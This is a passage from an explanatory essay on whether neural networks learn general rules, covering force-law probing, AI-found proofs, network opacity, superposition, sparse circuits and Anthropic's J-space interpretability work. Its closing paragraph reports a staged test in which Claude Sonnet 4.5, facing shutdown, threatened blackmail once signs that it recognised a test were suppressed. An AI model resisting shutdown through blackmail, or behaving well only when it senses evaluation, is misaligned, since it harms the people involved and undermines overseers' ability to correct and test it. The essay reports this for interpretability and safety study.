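Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and $r$ is the distance between them. If the network had learned this law, it should need very few examples to learn to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. In five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsense. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include the distance. When given predictions from a model trained on the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

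They conclude that the network relies on piecemeal heuristics, and their tests of Othello networks suggested the same. But the force test is difficult because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so a list of positions reveals little about that mass, while the force is proportional to it. This could explain some of the nonsense formulas. It is a weaker explanation for the failure within our own solar system, where the network had examples to learn the scale from.

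Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe could recover a bin's position with an $R^2$ of 0.86, too imprecise for calculating distances.

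Liu and colleagues trained new networks on plain coordinates, with some noise added to make the networks more robust, and varied how many past positions the networks could use. They then probed the networks for gravitational force and for the shape of the elliptical orbit, which Johannes Kepler had described before Newton explained it.

| Past positions available | $R^2$ for force | $R^2$ for the ellipse |
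|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

So a network that sees many past positions seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, while one that sees only two has to work from something like force. The probes don't prove that either network uses these quantities. In this simplified data the force depends only on the planet's position, so a probe might score well even if the network has computed very little. The reversal between the two rows is harder to explain this way.

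Fitting an ellipse is also a general rule, and it gave more accurate long-range predictions than the version based on force because it is less sensitive to noise. Nothing in the training favored Newton's law, which is better only for tasks that the training didn't include. Vafa and colleagues' original network, however, may have learned neither rule.

### New theorems

In all these experiments, people already knew the right method. In 2026, AI systems began to settle famous questions that nobody had been able to answer. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). In October, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture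 that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) describes the proof, which the proof checker Lean has verified, and the simpler versions that researchers found within days.

Coincidence can't explain such results. If a proof has 100 steps and a guess at each step has a one in ten chance of being right, the chance of guessing the whole proof is one in $10^{100}$. But a system that can check its attempts and try again needs much less skill than a perfect record would suggest. If each attempt has a one in a million chance of success, the chance that at least one of a million attempts succeeds is about 63 per cent. A published proof therefore shows that the model's chances were far better than guessing, but to know how much better, we also need to know how many attempts it made and how many problems it failed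 to solve.

A model might choose a proof step because of a spurious cue, such as a superficial resemblance to proofs it has seen. Lean will still reject the step if it doesn't follow logically. Distribution shift therefore can't make a finished proof invalid, even if the model's choice of steps was partly accidental.

The random seed probably doesn't explain the October result, because a separately trained model also reached it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's refutation without human input, ten days before OpenAI released its work.

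Success with proofs carries over unevenly to other research. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none completed any task to the standard it expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. No checker can detect that a model's idea is unoriginal or that the model has missed the point, so the model can't make up for weak judgement by trying again.

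A model could produce a valid proof using either a general method for finding proofs or a huge stock of tricks that each work on some problems, as in the bag of heuristics. Epoch's observation about reused ideas fits the stock of tricks slightly better, but human mathematicians reuse ideas too, and the addition studies show that partial rules can combine to form a general one.

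## In what sense are trained networks opaque, and can that change?

Nobody can read the weights of a model that proves theorems and tell whether it uses a general method or a huge stock of tricks. People call such models opaque, and the luck argument gets much of its appeal from this, because an output can seem to have no reason when nobody can find one. But "opaque" has several meanings, and networks are not opaque in the most literal one. Anybody who has a network can print out every number in it, which is why Hill called networks white boxes.

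### Where the opacity comes from

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts can't, in general, tell by inspecting it why it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is *training-opaque* if they can't tell by inspecting it how the training data led to its weights. The two missing explanations resemble two ways a doctor might justify a diagnosis, the first by pointing to the scan ("this patch on the scan looks like a tumour") and the second by pointing to past cases ("your symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer").

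Writers have blamed five properties of deep networks for their opacity. Søgaard tests each one by adding it to a model that people can easily follow and asking whether they still can. The models are small decision trees, which are nested if-else rules, and naive Bayes classifiers, which weigh the evidence from each input separately.

| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
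|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Works with continuous quantities | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | The output is not a weighted sum of the inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Internal quantities have no defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Learns from small batches in some order | No | Yes, if the order affects the result |

A decision tree that outputs "1" for red cylinders and blue boxes, and "0" for blue cylinders and red boxes, is nonlinear, but anyone can follow it. Naive Bayes is continuous, and small versions are also easy to follow. As for instrumentality, a hidden unit that combines two inputs is no stranger than mass, which is volume multiplied by density. So a unit's lack of a name, which Hill stressed, isn't what makes networks hard to understand.

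A model can be opaque because of its size, since nobody can keep track of a decision tree with a million branches. But size alone doesn't make a model training-opaque, which means that nobody can trace how training produced it. Each parameter of a naive Bayes classifier is a proportion that someone could calculate from the data, however large the classifier is. Even a network with two weights is training-opaque if its developers trained it on random batches and didn't record the order.

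Training history has no effect on inference-opacity. Søgaard imagines two networks with identical weights, one that reached them through training and one that got them by chance at random initialization, without seeing any data. The second case would be extremely unlikely, but the two networks would be equally easy or hard to interpret.

Søgaard suggests that no small model is inference-opaque. That seems right for the XOR networks with six hidden units, because a patient person can follow all their arithmetic, even if many rival explanations fit it. But size is a poor guide to how hard a large network is to understand. The length of the shortest good description matters more. For example, five cosines were enough to describe most of the output of Nanda and colleagues' addition network.

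Søgaard's proposal for reducing opacity takes this into account. It is to look for a simplified model $a$ of the original network $o$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i} \ell\left(y_i^a, y_i^o\right) + \lambda \lVert \theta^a \rVert_0$$

The first term measures how far the simplified model's outputs are from the original's, the second counts the simplified model's nonzero parameters, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the second term is weighted. Because the first term compares only outputs, the simplified model could match the original's outputs while computing them by a different method. Pruning alone doesn't make a network short enough, because removing 95% of a model's million parameters still leaves 50,000.

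Søgaard also cites the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulations in 2009. Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* if a scientist cannot know all the factors that matter for justifying claims based on it. Opacity therefore depends on the claim, and the same network can be transparent enough for one claim but not for another. Swapping the letters on a few X-rays is enough to justify saying that a network uses the letters, but justifying the claim that it uses only signs of disease would require knowing every cue it might respond to.

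### Why opacity is not evidence of luck

Whether a model is opaque and whether it works by accident are separate questions. The rule "If the bottom of the picture is green, it's a dog" is transparent but works only by accident, whereas a decision tree with a million correct branches is opaque even though its success isn't accidental.

Othello-GPT shows that a network can seem disordered because of how it is examined. Researchers could not read its representation of the board with linear probes until they relabelled the discs. Failing to find structure is therefore weak evidence that there is none, unless the search would have found any structure that existed. Readable features also prove little by themselves, since people can name dictionary entries from random networks, and a real pattern may still be an artefact in Buckner's sense.

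People are opaque too. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses the next patient with bushy eyebrows, neither she nor the patient can tell whether the eyebrows influenced her. Nobody concludes from this that medical diagnosis is luck. Mary would be harder to investigate than a network, because nobody can reset her memory and show her the same patient with thinner eyebrows.

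### More features than neurons

Even if trained networks contain structure, it is hard to see in their individual units. Researchers had found some units in image networks that responded to wheels or cars. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei recalls that when he and others at Anthropic, the AI company he runs, turned to language models, they found that most units responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. The main technical explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units by representing each feature as a pattern across many units.

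The smallest example has two units and three features, A, B and C. Each feature produces its own pattern of activity:

| Active feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.50 | −0.87 |

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying the units' activity by that feature's pattern and adding up the results. When only A is active, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and a rule that replaces negative numbers with zero leaves just A. When A and B are both active, each gets a reading of 0.5, while C gets −1, which the rule sets to zero. But when all three are active, the patterns cancel and both units are at zero, so the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

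Unit 1 responds to all three features and unit 2 responds to two of them. A researcher who examined the units one at a time would find neither that corresponds to a single feature, even though the network distinguishes all three.

Larger layers have much more room for features. In a layer of 4,096 units, two random directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64. If 25 other features are active, their combined interference with a given reading is roughly $\sqrt{25}/64 \approx 0.08$, which is small next to a signal of 1. With 4,096 others active, the interference would be as large as the signal. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the hypothesis as the idea that an ordinary network approximates a much larger, untangled one in which most connections are missing.

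Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to undo superposition by finding the patterns. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more.

Single units may be more useful for explaining a network than this account implies. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, shows that describing a model's computation takes about as few hidden units as autoencoder features. This is consistent with the finding that 28 units do most of the addition in Llama-3.1-8B, though each unit may still have more than one function.

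### Can people understand a large network?

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out the algorithms in a network from its parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it is mostly a mistake. They point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and they see no reason to expect more from following every neuron. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, about a billion times as much as a paragraph. If a paragraph could explain the model, they argue, engineers could probably have built something vastly smaller. A short explanation will also tend to leave out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and many of the dangers are in those cases.

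Hendrycks and Hiscott add that attempts to explain networks through their individual parts have a poor record. In 2021 researchers found a neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on another dataset it responded to quite different ones. In 2023 Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that handle a single task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. They prefer to study patterns across many neurons and to change those patterns directly, without first explaining how the neurons produce them.

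The compression argument is a good reason not to expect a paragraph that explains the whole model, but people may not need one to understand how the model works. They can understand how a library works without knowing what is in all its books, because they learn the cataloguing system and look up the rest when they need it. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a late-2025 essay by one of the researchers behind OpenAI's sparse networks, compares interpretability to a debugger, which lets a programmer stop a program and see what it is doing instead of guessing from its output.

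A good answer, from a comment under that essay, is that you can't be sure of an explanation for even one behaviour unless you know that nothing elsewhere in the network interferes with it. This is often hard to establish, because when researchers disable one part, other parts may compensate. Since the parts can change one another's effects, examining them one at a time may not be enough.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to show that trained networks contain explanations for researchers to find. They define structure as compressibility. A long list of a pendulum's positions is structured because an equation and a starting position can replace it, whereas a list of random numbers can't be shortened much. They argue that a network that does well on new data must have picked up regularities like the pendulum's, so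 its internal steps explain how it gets from input to output. An account of the network is *explanatorily faithful* if it matches those steps as well as the outputs.

This is a decent argument that networks which generalise contain structure, but it doesn't follow that people can understand that structure. A zip file, for example, is compressed but unreadable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge the gap and call the missing premise the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. They think mechanistic interpretability will fail if the conjecture is false. They also accept that some networks may contain memorised answers or faulty heuristics. Their definition of faithfulness has another problem. Matching an account's steps to a network's requires a map between them, and Sutter and colleagues showed that a complicated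 enough map can match almost anything.

Researchers also disagree about what they should expect to find. The *strong feature hypothesis* holds that everything a network represents is a direction in its activity, and that each direction has a meaning people can understand. If so, a complete catalogue of features would in principle describe the whole model, and researchers could check the catalogue for anything dangerous. There is plenty of evidence for the much weaker claim that many features are directions.

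There are good reasons to doubt the strong version. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a counter is meaningless to someone who knows only the program's inputs and outputs. A chess program may choose a move as the result of a long search without storing the reason anywhere. A bigger catalogue can even hide how a network works. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, six entries describe it well. A bigger catalogue might have nine entries, one for each combination, such as "red circle" or "blue square". These would fit the data but miss that the network represents colour and shape separately.

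Supporters can reply that they don't need the strong hypothesis. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explicitly leave open what form features take, and researchers who trace circuits also study how features interact. This reply is fair when the goal is to find particular mechanisms, but it doesn't help certify that a model contains nothing dangerous, because even a complete list of features would omit anything that isn't a feature.

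*An Ambitious Vision* responds to the poor record by arguing that circuits are getting simpler. A well-known 2022 circuit for a simple piece of language behaviour had more than 1,500 channels, spread over two dozen or more attention heads with 64 channels each. The newer sparse networks need about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of similar complexity. But these networks were designed to be readable, so the comparison is rather generous to them, as the essay partly concedes. It also acknowledges that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests its author can think of. Amodei was more confident, writing that he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most problems in models by 2027.

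### Networks with most of their connections removed

To make networks less tangled, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task with the rest of the network frozen at its average activity. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well.

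In one task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections and works like this:

1. One unit in the first layer becomes active at any opening quotation mark.
2. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. When the text is about to end, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.
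4. That value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

These parts can do the task on their own, and deleting them from the full network ruins its performance.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would treat a long nested list like a short flat one, because two opening brackets among 20 symbols give the same average, 0.1, as one among ten. The complete model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. This is strong evidence that the explanation is right, because the researchers predicted the failure from the circuit before they saw it. It also suggests that the ordinary networks use a similar average, though nobody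 had traced their circuits.

The bracket rule illustrates the dispute on a small scale. It is a real mechanism, simple enough to write down, and it depends on a cue that usually but not always accompanies the right answer.

Gao and colleagues picked three circuits to study by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) offers only a partial explanation for a task that required remembering a variable's type, and says that large parts of the models remain unexplained. Some nodes in the quotation circuit also do other things elsewhere in the code. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* therefore tests whether single weights have a consistent role across all kinds of text. A language model describes when a weight matters, and the weight passes only if the description holds on new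 text. More weights passed in two sparse transformers than in two ordinary ones.

Removing connections makes a network easier to understand but less capable for its size. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the method has produced readable networks only up to tens of millions of nonzero weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, making larger ones was still difficult, and sparse training still took much more computation than ordinary training. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse networks ever to match the best models. They hope instead to train a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between the two at each layer, but so far have only preliminary results.

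### Curves in the activity

*The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, suggests that some networks look messy because researchers expect straight lines where there are curves. Goodfire trained a small network to predict the next picture of a car in a valley, given the current state and whether the car accelerates left or right. The network represented the car's positions along a curve, with neighbouring positions next to each other.

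When the researchers moved the activity along the string, the car in the predicted picture moved smoothly over the hills. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the string, the picture became garbled, and sometimes the car jumped to a different place because the line crossed another part of the string. The months of the year, which language models arrange in a circle, are a simpler example. The midpoint of a straight line from January to July is the centre of the circle, which is also the midpoint between April and October and doesn't stand for any month.

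Curves are also a problem for dictionaries of directions. In a language model, Goodfire found a curve that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". A sparse autoencoder broke it into 23 features. The automatic descriptions of these features included words beginning with "Hor", words related to absorption, and the sides of triangles, but none mentioned rhyme. So a dictionary can describe each feature accurately and still miss what the features have in common.

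The car example is better evidence because the researchers changed the activity and got the effect they expected. But the network was small and they knew what to look for. For the rhyme curve, Goodfire doesn't give the model's size or report a similar intervention, and a curve that orders words by rhyme doesn't show how the model writes verse.

### A small readable part of a large model

The most ambitious results come from Anthropic's commercial models, whose sizes the company doesn't publish. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), by Gurnee and colleagues, mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeats the key tests on two others. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activity $h_\ell$ at one point in a text affects the final layer there and at later points, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

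$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's output step gives one direction for each word in its vocabulary. Activity along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the word, now or later. The researchers call the patterns that combine a few of these directions the *J-space*.

When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8, and "spider" appears in the J-space before it answers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with "ant", the answer became 6. A single edit, replacing "France" with "China", changed the answers to questions about the capital, language, continent and currency. This counts against the kind of fracture Kumar and colleagues suspect, at least for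 these questions, because if the model had a separate representation of France for each question, the edit would have changed at most one answer.

The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activity at any layer. To find out what it does, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space, which held only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, and the remainder. When they used the J-space part to change which item the model named, the new item was among the top five predictions in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they used the remainder. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that removing the J-space left the model fluent and able to find facts in a passage, but its success at reasoning in several steps fell almost to zero.

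The results partly support both sides of the dispute. The researchers read and changed intermediate steps in a large commercial model, which is hard to reconcile with Hendrycks and Hiscott's verdict that interpretability's returns were "roughly nonexistent". But they did it by studying patterns across many neurons, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, and they don't know what mechanism puts a concept into the J-space. Most of the model's activity is outside the J-space. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and no one can make sense of some readings elsewhere. The basic method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary. It can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all present, but not how the model relates them.

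Even this partial view can be useful. In a scenario staged by Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never resorted to blackmail, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space as it read the emails. When the researchers suppressed the directions for these and similar words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on signs that it was in a test, which are a spurious cue if the aim is to predict what it would do outside one. If no such words appear, it is much less safe to conclude that the model isn't responding to the test, because it may be doing so through activity that the method can't read.
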